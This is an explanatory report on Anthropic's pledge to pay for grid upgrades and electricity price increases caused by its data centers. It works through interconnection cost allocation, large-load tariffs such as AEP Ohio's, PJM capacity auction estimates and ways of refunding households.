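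As of Anthropic's 2 November update, its purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September, came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be canceled. The conditions include whether suppliers can obtain financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Some of the planned capacity may therefore arrive late or never, which would change both the total and the share the promise covers.

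In the October filing, Anthropic also told investors about the pledge.

### Whether coverage is too small to matter

The Register objected that Anthropic's own data centers make up only a small part of the US total. If the Texas and New York sites need as much overhead as the one in Louisiana, the three named sites will together draw about one gigawatt when complete. That would be about 5% of the 20.4 gigawatts that Epoch AI gives as the combined capacity of 99 large AI data centers, and less than 2% of the 61.8 gigawatts that 451 Research estimated for all US data centers in 2025.

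Anthropic could therefore keep its promise fully and households would still pay for most of the price increases that data centers cause. That is a good argument for industry-wide rules, which Anthropic has not claimed to replace. It is a weaker criticism of the pledge itself, because it would be odd to expect one company to pay for its competitors' demand. The exclusion of most of Anthropic's own demand is harder to defend, especially where a cloud company adds capacity because Anthropic has promised to rent it.

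Anthropic can reply that coverage will grow. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that the company has so far relied mostly on data centers that other companies built for themselves or for several customers, but plans to shift toward dedicated infrastructure. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to account for "a growing share" of its computing investment. It also has a financial reason to shift, because the short-term computing on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. It intends to replace such capacity as dedicated sites open.

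But Anthropic's cloud contracts are also growing. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and November filings, which were a week apart. Its agreements with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029.

Better Data Center Project cites analysts who expect Anthropic to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. If half of the 15 gigawatts added by then came from covered sites, covered capacity would rise from 1.2 to 8.7 gigawatts, or 29% of the total. If only a quarter did, the share would be about 16%. The covered share would at least double in both cases, but most of Anthropic's power would remain outside the direct commitments unless it extended them to cloud sites.

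Increasing the share of Anthropic's computing that the pledge covers would not necessarily help households near the data centers that Anthropic leaves. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period. If Anthropic moved that work to a new site of its own, SpaceX could use the Colossus computers itself or rent them to someone else, and they would keep drawing power. The pledge would then cover a larger share of Anthropic's computing, but total demand for electricity would have risen by the amount the new site uses.

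## Working out and paying for grid upgrades

Even where the pledge clearly applies, someone must work out which grid upgrades are "needed to interconnect" the data center before Anthropic can pay for 100% of them. The local utility does most of this, often years before the data center opens, by listing the equipment, estimating the cost and applying the rules on who pays.

### From connection request to contract

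A developer first tells the utility where the data center will be, the most power it will draw and when it needs service. Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid and simulate the most demanding hours of the year. They repeat the simulation, removing one line or transformer at a time, because the grid has to keep working when any single part fails. They look for a fix wherever a line would overload or the voltage would drop too far.

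The study lists the equipment needed, with costs and construction times. Some of the equipment will be next to the data center, and some may be many miles away. The utility then divides the cost between the new customer and other customers, following rules that state or federal regulators have approved. A contract records how much power the new customer reserves, which equipment it pays for and what it owes if it leaves early. The customer pays either before construction or later, through its monthly bills.

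In *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts*, Jacobs (2025) followed one request through this process in Maryland. A customer wanted 300 megawatts as soon as possible. The utility, part of the FirstEnergy group, planned two projects costing $20.8 million and $14.6 million and gave each a tracking number. Those tracking numbers later appeared in the regional transmission plan of PJM, the grid operator. The utility could then add the whole $35.4 million to the transmission rates that all its customers pay.

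No regulator had to decide that this was fair. Utilities tell PJM about local projects like these, but PJM does not approve them. State regulators later receive one total for transmission costs, with no record of which customer made each project necessary.

### Which upgrades count as needed

Anthropic's wording is clear for equipment that serves only the data center, such as the substation at its gate and the short line leading to it. Nobody would have built this equipment without the data center. The study gives its cost, and Anthropic meets its pledge here if it pays the full amount.

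It is harder to work out who should pay for network upgrades, which are improvements to shared parts of the grid, such as thicker wires on an existing line or a larger transformer in a substation that also serves a town. Utilities usually spread the cost over all customers, on the theory that everyone uses the network. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reported an expert's view that local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, while regional upgrades raise more complex questions about who benefits.

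The order in which customers apply can decide who seems responsible for an upgrade. Suppose a line has 500 megawatts to spare. The first data center takes 400 and needs no upgrade. The second asks for 300, and the utility has to build a new line for $100 million. Both made the new line necessary, but only the second data center's study will list it. A utility can avoid this by studying several requests together and dividing the cost, although each developer's share then changes whenever another drops out. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM proposed a single one-year review of requests from large customers and power plants.

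There are also several defensible ways to divide the cost of that line. Suppose it adds 800 megawatts of capacity, of which a data center uses 500. Suppose also that the utility would have needed the line four years later anyway, and that the data center accounts for 22% of the electricity the utility sells.

| Rule for dividing a $100 million line | Data center's share |
|---|---|
| The customer that triggered the upgrade pays for all of it | $100 million |
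| Each customer pays for the new capacity it uses | $62.5 million |
| The data center pays only for having the line four years early, at 8% interest | $26.5 million |
| Every customer pays the same amount per kilowatt-hour | $22 million |

A company could pay any of these amounts and say it had covered its share. Anthropic's promise to pay 100% points to the first rule. Under a reasonable test, Anthropic would pay the full cost of any upgrade listed in the connection study, even if a nearby suburb benefits.

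That test fails for large regional lines. A grid operator may plan one because of twenty data centers, several retiring power plants and ordinary growth in demand, so no single customer's study will show that the customer needs the line. The cost can also reach customers of several utilities. *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, by the Indiana consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, lists $896 million of transmission upgrades for one Meta data center. It assigns $9 million of that to customers of AES Indiana and $210 million to customers of Duke, another utility. If Anthropic's demand contributed to the need for such a line, the company would need an agreed formula to work out what it owed, and the February pledge doesn't include one.

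### Paying up front or through monthly bills

When a developer pays up front, the utility builds the equipment with the developer's money, so other customers have no debt to take over if the developer later goes bankrupt. Utilities also report these payments in public filings, as "customer advances" or "contributions in aid of construction". But the developer has to find the money before the site earns anything.

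Anthropic chose to pay monthly, which utilities have a reason to prefer. They earn a regulated profit on equipment they finance themselves, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Connection Costs* points out that prepayment would reduce that profit.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on upgrades for a data center and recovers the money in equal yearly payments over 15 years at 8%, which covers interest and profit. The yearly payment is

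$200 million × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁵) = $23.4 million.

Over 15 years the data center would pay about $350 million. As with a mortgage, the early payments would go mostly to interest, along with profit. In the first year, $16 million would cover interest and profit, and only $7.4 million would reduce the debt. If the customer left after five years, it would have paid $117 million, but about $157 million of the original $200 million would remain unpaid.

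That remainder is a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of equipment built for a customer who leaves or uses less than expected. Another data center might move in and take over the payments. Otherwise the utility will probably ask its regulator to let it collect the money from its other customers. In the earlier examples, those customers use about 15.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they took over the remaining ten years of payments, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.35 more each month.

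Utilities often recover the cost of grid equipment over several decades, which lowers the yearly payment but raises this risk. Over 40 years at the same 8%, the data center would owe only $16.8 million a year, but after five years it would have paid off less than $5 million of the debt and still owe $195 million.

Monthly payments can also fall short of the full cost while the customer stays. In the earlier example of a $300 million connection, a data center on ordinary rates paid $8 million of the $36 million annual cost, and other customers paid the rest. Anthropic's method therefore requires a charge on top of the ordinary rate, large enough to collect the full cost. With that charge, a long contract and good security against default, monthly payments can protect households about as well as payment up front.

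### How a large-load tariff protects other customers

Some of that protection can come from a large-load tariff, a regulator-approved set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and other parts of the state, has one of the best-known. Ohio's regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the tariff in July 2025 after its staff, AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and others reached a settlement.

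AEP Ohio's tariff applies to new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. Its main term is a minimum payment, which, according to Utility Dive, is based on the contracted capacity or the customer's highest monthly demand over the previous 11 months. The minimum can reach 85% of the contracted capacity, up from 65% under the earlier terms. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and never draws more than 40 still pays as if it had drawn 85. The minimum also discourages developers from reserving far more capacity than they need.

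The contract lasts up to 12 years, including as many as four years in which the data center builds up to full use. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that payments in those first years depend on a rising share of the contracted load, 50% in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90%. After eight years the customer may leave with three years' notice, or leave immediately and pay a fee, which the law firm Vorys puts at three years of minimum charges.

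A contract gives a utility little protection if the company that signed it has no money, and developers often set up a separate company for each data center. AEP Ohio therefore requires collateral, in the form of cash or a guarantee, that it can claim if the customer defaults. The requirements are stricter for customers without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves. A financial sponsor can provide the collateral if it also signs the contract. Anthropic's landlords usually hold the utility contracts, and Anthropic's guarantee of up to $500 million of one landlord's power contract serves a similar purpose.

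In the $200 million example, suppose the utility sets its charge so that a customer paying for its full contracted capacity would cover the $23.4 million a year. At the 85% minimum, the customer pays $19.9 million a year. If it leaves after five years and still owes the minimum for the other seven years of its contract, those payments are worth about $103 million when it leaves. The unpaid cost at that point is $157 million, so others would have to pay the remaining amount, more than $50 million. About two-thirds of that shortfall exists because the contract ends three years before the debt does.

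Leaving after eight years would be worse for other customers, because the unpaid cost would be $122 million and the exit fee only about $60 million. Counting the lower payments in the first years, which these sums ignore, would widen both gaps. AEP Ohio's terms would still protect other customers far better than a contract with no minimum. Full protection requires either a contract that lasts as long as the repayment or an exit fee equal to the unpaid cost.

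Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, wrote in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that their alternative would have shifted more costs onto households. The Counsel was not neutral, because it had negotiated the settlement. Even so, a company that already plans to pay its full costs gives up little by accepting terms like these.

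Jacobs's more basic criticism is that minimum payments and deposits "do not change who pays for the new costs". They make a data center keep paying its own bill, but that bill may cover only a small part of the cost of the equipment built for it. Indiana may be an example. Indiana Michigan Power agreed on large-load terms with data center companies and ratepayer advocates, according to IBJ's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*, and the state regulator later approved the tariff. Yet Citizens Action Coalition says the utility is shifting onto its customers more than $400 million in costs for connecting a Google data center in Fort Wayne and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle.

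Anthropic is the main user of New Carlisle, so if the group is right, households in Indiana are helping to pay to connect computers that mostly run Claude. The February pledge probably doesn't entitle them to compensation.

### Evidence that other customers have paid

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has published the most detailed count of connection costs that utilities passed on. Jacobs, who wrote the study, read the plans that utilities presented to PJM and identified transmission projects needed only to connect data centers. In 2024, 130 of these projects in seven states cost a total of $4.36 billion. Virginia had 60 projects costing almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37 costing $1.3 billion. The utilities described only six of the 130 as paid for by the customer.

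The original study gives $4.4 billion for 2024 alone. The total for 2022 to 2024 was about $5 billion, although the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy gives $4.4 billion for that period. By September 2025, Jacobs had found another $2.5 billion in that year's plans.

These sums are construction costs that utilities recover over many years, so the study goes too far when it describes them as money that consumers have already paid. At the 12% annual cost used in the earlier examples, $4.36 billion would add about $520 million a year to transmission rates across the seven states. Data centers pay transmission rates too, so part of that would come from them. Some of the projects may also shrink or never go ahead.

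The study could also have missed payments that customers made under private contracts. Jacobs acknowledges this possibility but says that utilities had not subtracted any such money when they calculated their transmission rates. That makes it hard to dismiss the main finding that utilities in these states routinely charged everyone for lines that served one customer, a practice that was legal.

None of the three sites Anthropic has named is in PJM, but that offers little reassurance. Jacobs considers PJM's process more transparent than those of many other regions, where similar costs would be harder to find.

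New power plants already have to pay for the transmission built to connect them, and the Union of Concerned Scientists wants FERC to apply the same rule to large customers. The US Department of Energy proposed a similar rule in 2025, under which customers of at least 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission system would pay 100% of network upgrade costs, according to Dorsey's *Energy Law November in Review* (2025). Some utilities also want a similar change. FirstEnergy, whose Maryland project Jacobs traced, asked FERC in June 2026 to make data centers pay their transmission connection costs, as Howland reported in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* (2026).

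That month FERC ordered grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states said the order for PJM failed to address who pays for network upgrades. Where the rules still spread these costs across customers, Anthropic would have to pay more than the utility charges it to keep its pledge.

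### Google's agreement with AES Indiana

A recent case in Indiana shows that two sides can disagree about whether a company has paid 100%. AES Indiana, which serves 533,000 customers in and around Indianapolis, will supply a Google data center in Monrovia that will initially need 390 megawatts. The state regulator approved the arrangement on 7 October 2026. AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs* describes a contract of at least 15 years with minimum payments, financial guarantees and exit terms. The utility says Google will pay for "every dollar of new infrastructure" that the data center needs.

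*Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (Cassel, 2026) reports that the companies and regulators say Google will pay all the costs of the $737 million project, but the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition fears that ratepayers could have to pay for $74 million in transmission upgrades. In June, the group had asked the regulator to make the data center pay all network upgrade costs, even if it closed early (Citizens Action Coalition, *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal*, 2026).

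Both sides could be right. The regulator found that Google should cover at least 100% of the extra cost of serving it, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. A customer can meet that standard if its total payments at least equal the total extra cost, even if the utility includes the cost of a particular line in everyone's rates.

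AES Indiana estimates that Google will also contribute about $300 million toward the utility's existing fixed costs if it uses only the contractual minimum, and more than $770 million if it uses as much as forecast. The utility advertises only the larger figure. Over 15 years, the smaller one is still $20 million a year, while the disputed upgrades would cost about $9 million a year at the 12% rate used above. If the estimate is correct, AES Indiana's other customers would save money overall even if they paid for all $74 million of the upgrades. They could still lose money if Google left early, which is why the consumer group's request about closure matters.

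Anthropic's pledge is stricter than this, because the company promised both to cover price increases and to pay for 100% of the necessary upgrades. A deal that lowered other customers' bills overall would keep the first promise, but it would still break the second if those customers had to pay for a network upgrade.

Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation because AES Indiana marked the rates as confidential, along with the length of the contract and the name of the Google affiliate that signed it. The utility now gives the minimum length on its website, but its description of the deal there does not include the rates.

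### When a large customer lowers other bills

AES Indiana's estimate relies on a large customer helping to pay for the existing grid. Other customers' bills fall only if that customer pays more than the extra cost of serving it.

Suppose a 500-megawatt data center runs constantly and needs the $200 million upgrade from the earlier example. It uses about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If it pays one cent per kilowatt-hour for the grid, on top of the cost of the power itself, the utility collects $44 million a year. Of that, $23.4 million covers the new equipment, and the remaining $20.6 million could save a typical household about $1.19 a month. If the utility charges only half a cent to win the customer, it collects $22 million, and other customers have to cover a small loss. The same happens if the price is one cent but the data center uses half as much electricity as planned.

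Some evidence suggests that large customers have covered their own costs. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, reviewed the available quantitative analyses and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers under existing rates. Some of the analyses found that data centers paid more than it cost to serve them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Union of Concerned Scientists, which looked only at connection costs. A data center could cover the total cost of serving it even if all customers share the cost of its line. E3 also warned that regulators will need to regularly update how they divide costs as demand grows, so its finding may not hold in the future.

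Even a real surplus may not reach households. A Pennsylvania utility, Duquesne Light, told its regulator that it uses revenue from data centers to lower rates only for its largest class of customers. Jacobs argues that this is standard practice in the United States, while all customers pay to connect those data centers.

Between rate reviews, extra revenue can go to a utility's shareholders, so Citizens Action Coalition wanted AES Indiana to return any excess earnings from the Google project through a quarterly adjustment to bills. In July the group also asked to present evidence on the project's effects in the utility's general rate case, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026).

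The largest uncertainty is often the price in the contract. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative warns that utilities competing for data centers can offer them discounts and recover the money from the public. In northern Indiana, Citizens Action Coalition signed a confidentiality agreement to see the terms between Amazon and the utility NIPSCO. It calculated that Amazon would pay about $2 billion less over the contract than it would at the transmission rates steel mills and similar customers pay, according to the July issue of its *Citizen Power* (2026). The group says the terms will stay secret indefinitely, so the public cannot check its figure or the utility's.

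### What is public about Anthropic's own contracts

Anthropic gave no details of any agreements with energy companies when it announced its pledge, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity infrastructure costs to protect consumers*. The pledge does not list any utilities, upgrades or amounts. The guarantee and fuel-cost terms in the October prospectus also do not show who is paying for any particular substation or line.

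Such contracts may be under the landlord's name or Anthropic's, so a search needs to cover both. Anthropic's payments are also harder to find because it chose to pay through monthly charges. An up-front payment would appear in the utility's accounts as a customer contribution, but a monthly charge may be indistinguishable from ordinary revenue unless the utility reports it separately. Anthropic could solve this by publishing, for each site, the connection study's list of upgrades, their cost and the amount it has agreed to pay toward each one.

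In November 2025, after a public proceeding, FERC approved a contract between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO that sets out how Amazon will pay for the grid upgrades a new data center needs. Some participants asked FERC to consider how the data center would affect energy and capacity costs for other customers, but FERC refused, saying those questions were outside the case.

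## Estimating and repaying the effect of new demand on prices

Where new power generation is not yet running, Anthropic promised to work with utilities and external experts to "estimate and cover" the price effects of its data centers. This requires estimating what prices would have been without the data center. Analysts can do this in several reasonable ways, and their results may differ by tens of millions of dollars a year for a single data center.

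### The basic calculation

An analyst models the market with the data center included and checks that the model reproduces the actual price. They then remove the data center's demand, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The price effect is the difference between the two prices, multiplied by the amount of electricity that everyone else buys.

Suppose a region's other customers need 10,000 megawatts of capacity and a new data center needs 500. The capacity auction sets a price of $130 per megawatt per day, and the model shows that it would have been $100 without the data center. The other customers pay an extra

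10,000 megawatts × $30 × 365 days = $109.5 million a year.

The data center's own capacity bill is 500 × $130 × 365, or $23.7 million. A company that paid only that bill would cover less than a fifth of what the data center added to the region's capacity costs. A household that draws two kilowatts at the peak would pay $1.83 more a month.

Because the auction pays every plant the same price, most of the $109.5 million goes to the owners of plants that would have been available anyway.

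Some customers avoid the increase, at least for a while. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) notes that the auction's total value is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have bought capacity under private contracts. If such arrangements covered 20% of other customers' demand in the example, the effect would fall to $87.6 million. When the contracts expire, their replacements will probably reflect the higher price.

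### When two data centers cause the increase together

Now suppose the region has enough cheap spare capacity for one 500-megawatt data center but not for two. Anthropic and another company each open one in the same year. The price would have stayed at $100 with either data center alone, but it rises to $130 with both. Existing customers again pay $109.5 million more.

If the analyst removes only Anthropic's data center, the price falls back to $100, which suggests that Anthropic caused the whole increase. Removing only the other company's data center gives the same result, so charging each company for its apparent effect would repay customers twice. But if the analyst starts with neither data center and adds only one, the price doesn't move, so each company could say it owes nothing.

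| Rule | Anthropic pays | Other company pays | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each data center separately from the full market | $109.5 million | $109.5 million | $219 million |
| Add each one separately to a market with neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Charge whoever arrives last, if Anthropic came first | $0 | $109.5 million | $109.5 million |
| Average the results over both orders of arrival | $54.75 million | $54.75 million | $109.5 million |
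| Divide the total by megawatts | $54.75 million | $54.75 million | $109.5 million |

Economists call the average over all possible orders the Shapley value. Here it gives the same result as dividing the cost by megawatts only because the data centers are the same size. If the other company needed 250 megawatts and the price still rose only with both present, the Shapley value would split the cost equally, since both data centers would be equally necessary for the increase. Dividing by megawatts would charge Anthropic $73 million and the other company $36.5 million.

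Dividing the total by megawatts is probably the better rule for a voluntary promise. Calculating the Shapley value for hundreds of data centers would require a very large number of model runs and details of competitors' plans. Anyone can check a megawatt share once the total and the size of each data center are public. Customers would not be fully repaid if the other company refused to pay, but Anthropic would have covered its own share.

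The choice of rule matters most when supply is very short. PJM's July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short and reached the maximum price of $325. Without one 500-megawatt data center, the shortfall would still have been more than 6,000 megawatts, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the maximum. Each company could therefore remove its own data center from the model, find no price effect and conclude that it owed nothing, even though the companies together had added billions of dollars to the cost.

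### The market monitor's reruns in PJM

The most important real-world counterfactual estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets for abuses. It has estimated the effect of data centers on each of the last four main capacity auctions. The monitor starts with the actual auction and removes data centers from the forecast of peak demand, which reduces the amount of capacity PJM has to buy. It then recalculates the price and total cost. The American Public Power Association describes the first of these studies as the monitor's seventh set of "sensitivity analyses" of the same auction, which change an assumption to see how much the result depends on it.

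| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total auction cost | Amount due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

RTO Insider reported the monitor's estimate for 2025, and Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives those for the next two years. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, gave Utility Dive the latest figure. By these estimates, data centers account for $29.4 billion of the four auctions' $63.6 billion total cost.

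The monitor also reports the effect for 2026 as an 82.1% increase. This figure is consistent with the 45% in the table because it compares the added cost with what the auction would have cost without data centers.

The falling share does not mean that data centers now matter less, because a price cap limits the price with data centers included. Pennsylvania's governor and PJM agreed on the cap, which has applied to the last three auctions. The monitor calculated that the auction for 2027 would have cost $26.3 billion without the agreed limits. PJM simulated the auction for 2028 without the limits and found a price of $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, although PJM cautioned that plant owners might have made different offers without a cap.

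The same figures show that other causes would have made capacity much more expensive even without new data centers. Subtracting the data center share leaves $5.4 billion for 2025 and $10.1 billion for 2028. The auction for 2024 cost only $2.2 billion in total, although Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, was not yet buying through it.

Most of the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers comes from ones that had not been built at the time of the auction. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that forecast data centers raised prices by 61%, compared with 4% for existing and committed ones. The monitor attributed $21.3 billion of the cost of three auctions to forecast demand. The *Watchdog* headline attributes $47 billion over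 three years to unbuilt data centers, but that is roughly the total cost of those auctions. The split between existing and forecast data centers can also depend on which group the analyst removes first, as in the example with two companies.

Monitoring Analytics' August *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimated that wholesale power in PJM, which cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, would have cost $106.05 without the data centers' effect on capacity. If suppliers passed on the whole difference, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $9.43 more each month. The estimate leaves out effects on energy prices and transmission costs, which Bowring says data centers have also raised.

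The monitor's totals measure the increase in all auction payments, including what data centers pay for their own capacity, so they cover slightly more than Anthropic promised to estimate. In the earlier example, this method would give $133.2 million instead of $109.5 million. Bowring told Industrial Info Resources that the $6.3 billion "is not something the data centers are actually paying themselves", which is slightly too strong, because data centers that are running also pay the capacity price. Dividing the monitor's total by megawatts therefore gives an upper limit on what each company would owe. A company with 1% of the data center demand in the latest forecast would owe at most $63 million for the year.

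### Criticisms of the reruns

Some critics blame PJM more than the data centers for higher prices. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimated that errors in the model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their argument is worth taking seriously, although their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the reconstruction and benefits from the attention.

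Both estimates could be right. When supply is tight, removing data centers would lower the price, and correcting the planning model might too. Adding the $12 billion to the monitor's figure would count some of the same dollars twice. When calculating repayments, it makes sense to keep PJM's actual rules in both versions of the auction, because customers paid under those rules and flaws in the market should not reduce what a company owes.

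Plant closures also make it harder to estimate how much new demand raises prices. In September 2026, the consulting firm Synapse published a study ordered by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In its introduction to the study, the commission blamed rising prices on growing demand, plant retirements and the slow arrival of new supply. The monitor says that data centers did not cause the entire increase in capacity costs, though it calls them the primary reason for the tight market.

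Whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the result. PJM (2024) objected that the monitor's first reruns of the auction for 2025, which came before its work on data centers, ignored some of the monitor's own recent recommendations. PJM argued that under a different set of rules, the same auction would have reached the maximum price everywhere. The objection is weaker against the data center reruns, which mainly change demand. But it is a good reason not to let a company choose the scenarios that determine how much it has to pay.

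The monitor's preferred remedy is for PJM to run the main auction without data centers and hold a separate one for those that do not bring their own power. The main auction would then directly set the price for everyone else, so nobody would have to estimate it. In November 2026, the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* (Howland, 2026).

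Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the White House pledge under PJM's current rules and that the only way to keep it is a separate auction. Anthropic's offer suggests that a company could instead leave the auction as it is and refund the difference afterward, as long as someone credible calculates the amount and the money reaches the people who paid.

### How the calculation changes in Texas and Louisiana

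New York also holds capacity auctions, so the method above should work fairly well for Anthropic's site in Niagara County. The sites in Texas and Louisiana need different calculations.

Texas has no capacity price to compare, so the analyst has to model the energy market hour by hour, with and without the data center, and multiply the price difference in each hour by the amount of electricity other customers used in that hour. A few hours of shortage can account for most of the estimated cost.

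Suppose a data center of about 200 megawatts, close to the likely size of the Mitchell County site, raises the price by 2 cents per megawatt-hour in 8,700 ordinary hours of the year, when other customers use 60,000 megawatts. That costs them about $10.4 million. In the 60 hours when supply is tightest, they use 80,000 megawatts and the data center raises the price by $5 per megawatt-hour, which costs them another $24 million. In this invented example, about 70% of the added cost comes in less than 1% of the year.

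In a mild year without shortages, most of that $24 million would disappear. Anthropic could pay according to each year's actual weather or a steady amount based on an average over many years. Paying by actual weather would match what customers paid, but it would make the company's costs hard to predict. Many Texas households have fixed-price contracts, so they would notice an increase only when they renewed.

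In Louisiana, where Entergy charges regulated rates, the analyst would compare the utility's total costs instead of two market prices:

effect on other customers = (costs with the data center − costs without it) − what the data center pays.

Hut 8's campus will draw up to 330 megawatts. If Entergy builds that much new generation at $2.4 billion a gigawatt, the cost implied by Moody's figures, and recovers 12% of the cost each year, it would need to collect $95 million a year. If the campus runs at 80% of its maximum and the extra fuel costs $30 per megawatt-hour, fuel would add $69 million, for a total of $164 million. At 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for generation, the campus would pay $150 million, and other customers would have to cover the remaining $14 million. At 7.5 cents, it would pay $173 million, and other customers would save $9 million.

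The result depends largely on the price in the contract and on whether Entergy has to build anything. *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cites North Dakota, where rates fell by nearly one cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, at least partly because of data centers. It also notes that regulators have no agreed way to test whether a special contract makes a customer pay the costs that customer causes.

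Joint effects are as hard to divide among customers here as in an auction. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will use more than three times as much electricity as New Orleans, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. If Entergy plans new plants for Meta, Hut 8 and ordinary growth together, someone has to decide which of them made each plant necessary. Entergy also trades in a regional market that covers much of the Midwest and South, so a complete estimate would include any effect on prices there.

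### Choices that change the amount

Which area to compensate is the simplest choice and one of the most important. Suppose that in the PJM-style example, only 2,000 of the other customers' 10,000 megawatts are in the data center's state. A company that compensated only customers in that state would pay $21.9 million of the $109.5 million. Anthropic did not limit its promise to people nearby, so the whole market seems the right area.

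Anthropic should also avoid offsetting higher bills in one place against lower bills in another. If its data centers lowered bills in Louisiana and raised them in New York, the net national change might be close to zero, but New York households would still pay more because of Anthropic.

The choice of years is harder, because capacity auctions set prices long before anyone uses the power. PJM's July 2026 auction took place about 23 months before the year it covers. A company that counted only data centers that existed at the time of the auction would ignore about 95% of the cost that the monitor attributed to data centers in December 2025. It would be fairer to count a data center from the first year its forecast demand affects the price.

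The effect on prices can also continue after new generation starts. Suppose Anthropic brought a new power plant online on 1 September 2028. The July 2026 auction fixed PJM's capacity price until the end of May 2029, so customers would keep paying the higher price for another nine months. In the worked example, that would cost them about $82 million. Under a literal reading of the pledge, Anthropic could stop paying in September.

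Estimates must also account for how prices affect which power plants owners build or close. In the worked example, an old plant might have closed at the $100 price, raising the price without the data center to $110. The data center would then add $20 to the price and cost others $73 million. The $130 price might instead attract new plants that bring it down to $110 a few years later, which would reduce the annual cost to others to $36.5 million. A model that holds supply fixed leaves out both possibilities and may overstate the effect in later years.

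So far, high prices have attracted little new supply in PJM. New plants and expansions of existing ones made up only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in its July 2026 auction. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, says investors are wary because data center growth is uncertain and PJM may change its rules. In its report on the previous auction, PJM attributed the shortfall to the surge in data center demand and global supply chain problems. Holding supply fixed therefore seems reasonable for recent auctions, but an estimate for the 2030s would need to model new construction.

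Gas prices matter most for the energy part of the bill. Suppose the last plant needed without the data center burns 7 units of gas per megawatt-hour, and the next one burns 8. When gas costs $4 a unit, running the less efficient plant raises the electricity price from $28 to $32 per megawatt-hour. When gas costs $8, the price rises from $56 to $64, so the same demand from the data center has twice the effect.

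A company could agree in advance to use an expected gas price, which would make its payments easier to budget. But if gas cost more than expected, customers would pay the difference, so using actual prices fits the promise better. The estimate should also include any increase in the gas price caused by data centers' demand for fuel, although one company's contribution would be difficult to measure.

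Gas prices explain only part of the increase in PJM's average energy price, which rose from $51.75 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $72.54 a year later. Monitoring Analytics attributes 35% of the increase to fuel and other supplies, and 45% to penalty prices that apply when the grid operator lets a power line exceed its limit. The largest lines exceeded their limits mainly during a winter storm in January, but lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" also exceeded theirs for several hours on 26 May. The monitor argues that PJM applied many of these penalties wrongly. To estimate a data center's effect on energy prices, an analyst would therefore have to model individual power lines and the operator's decisions, as well as fuel costs. Statistical studies of retail bills can provide a separate check.

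### Ways to return the money

Once the parties agree on an amount, they have to get it to the customers who paid. Suppose that in the worked example, 2.5 million households each draw two kilowatts at the peak and together account for half of the other customers' demand. Their share is $54.75 million, or $1.83 per household per month.

A bill credit is the easiest method for customers to see. An auditor could multiply the credit by the number of accounts and compare the result with Anthropic's payment. A flat credit is simple but gives too little to households that use a lot of electricity at peak times, and a credit for each kilowatt-hour would only roughly match the original cost. Tenants whose rent includes electricity might receive nothing. The utility would also have to change its billing, usually with the regulator's approval.

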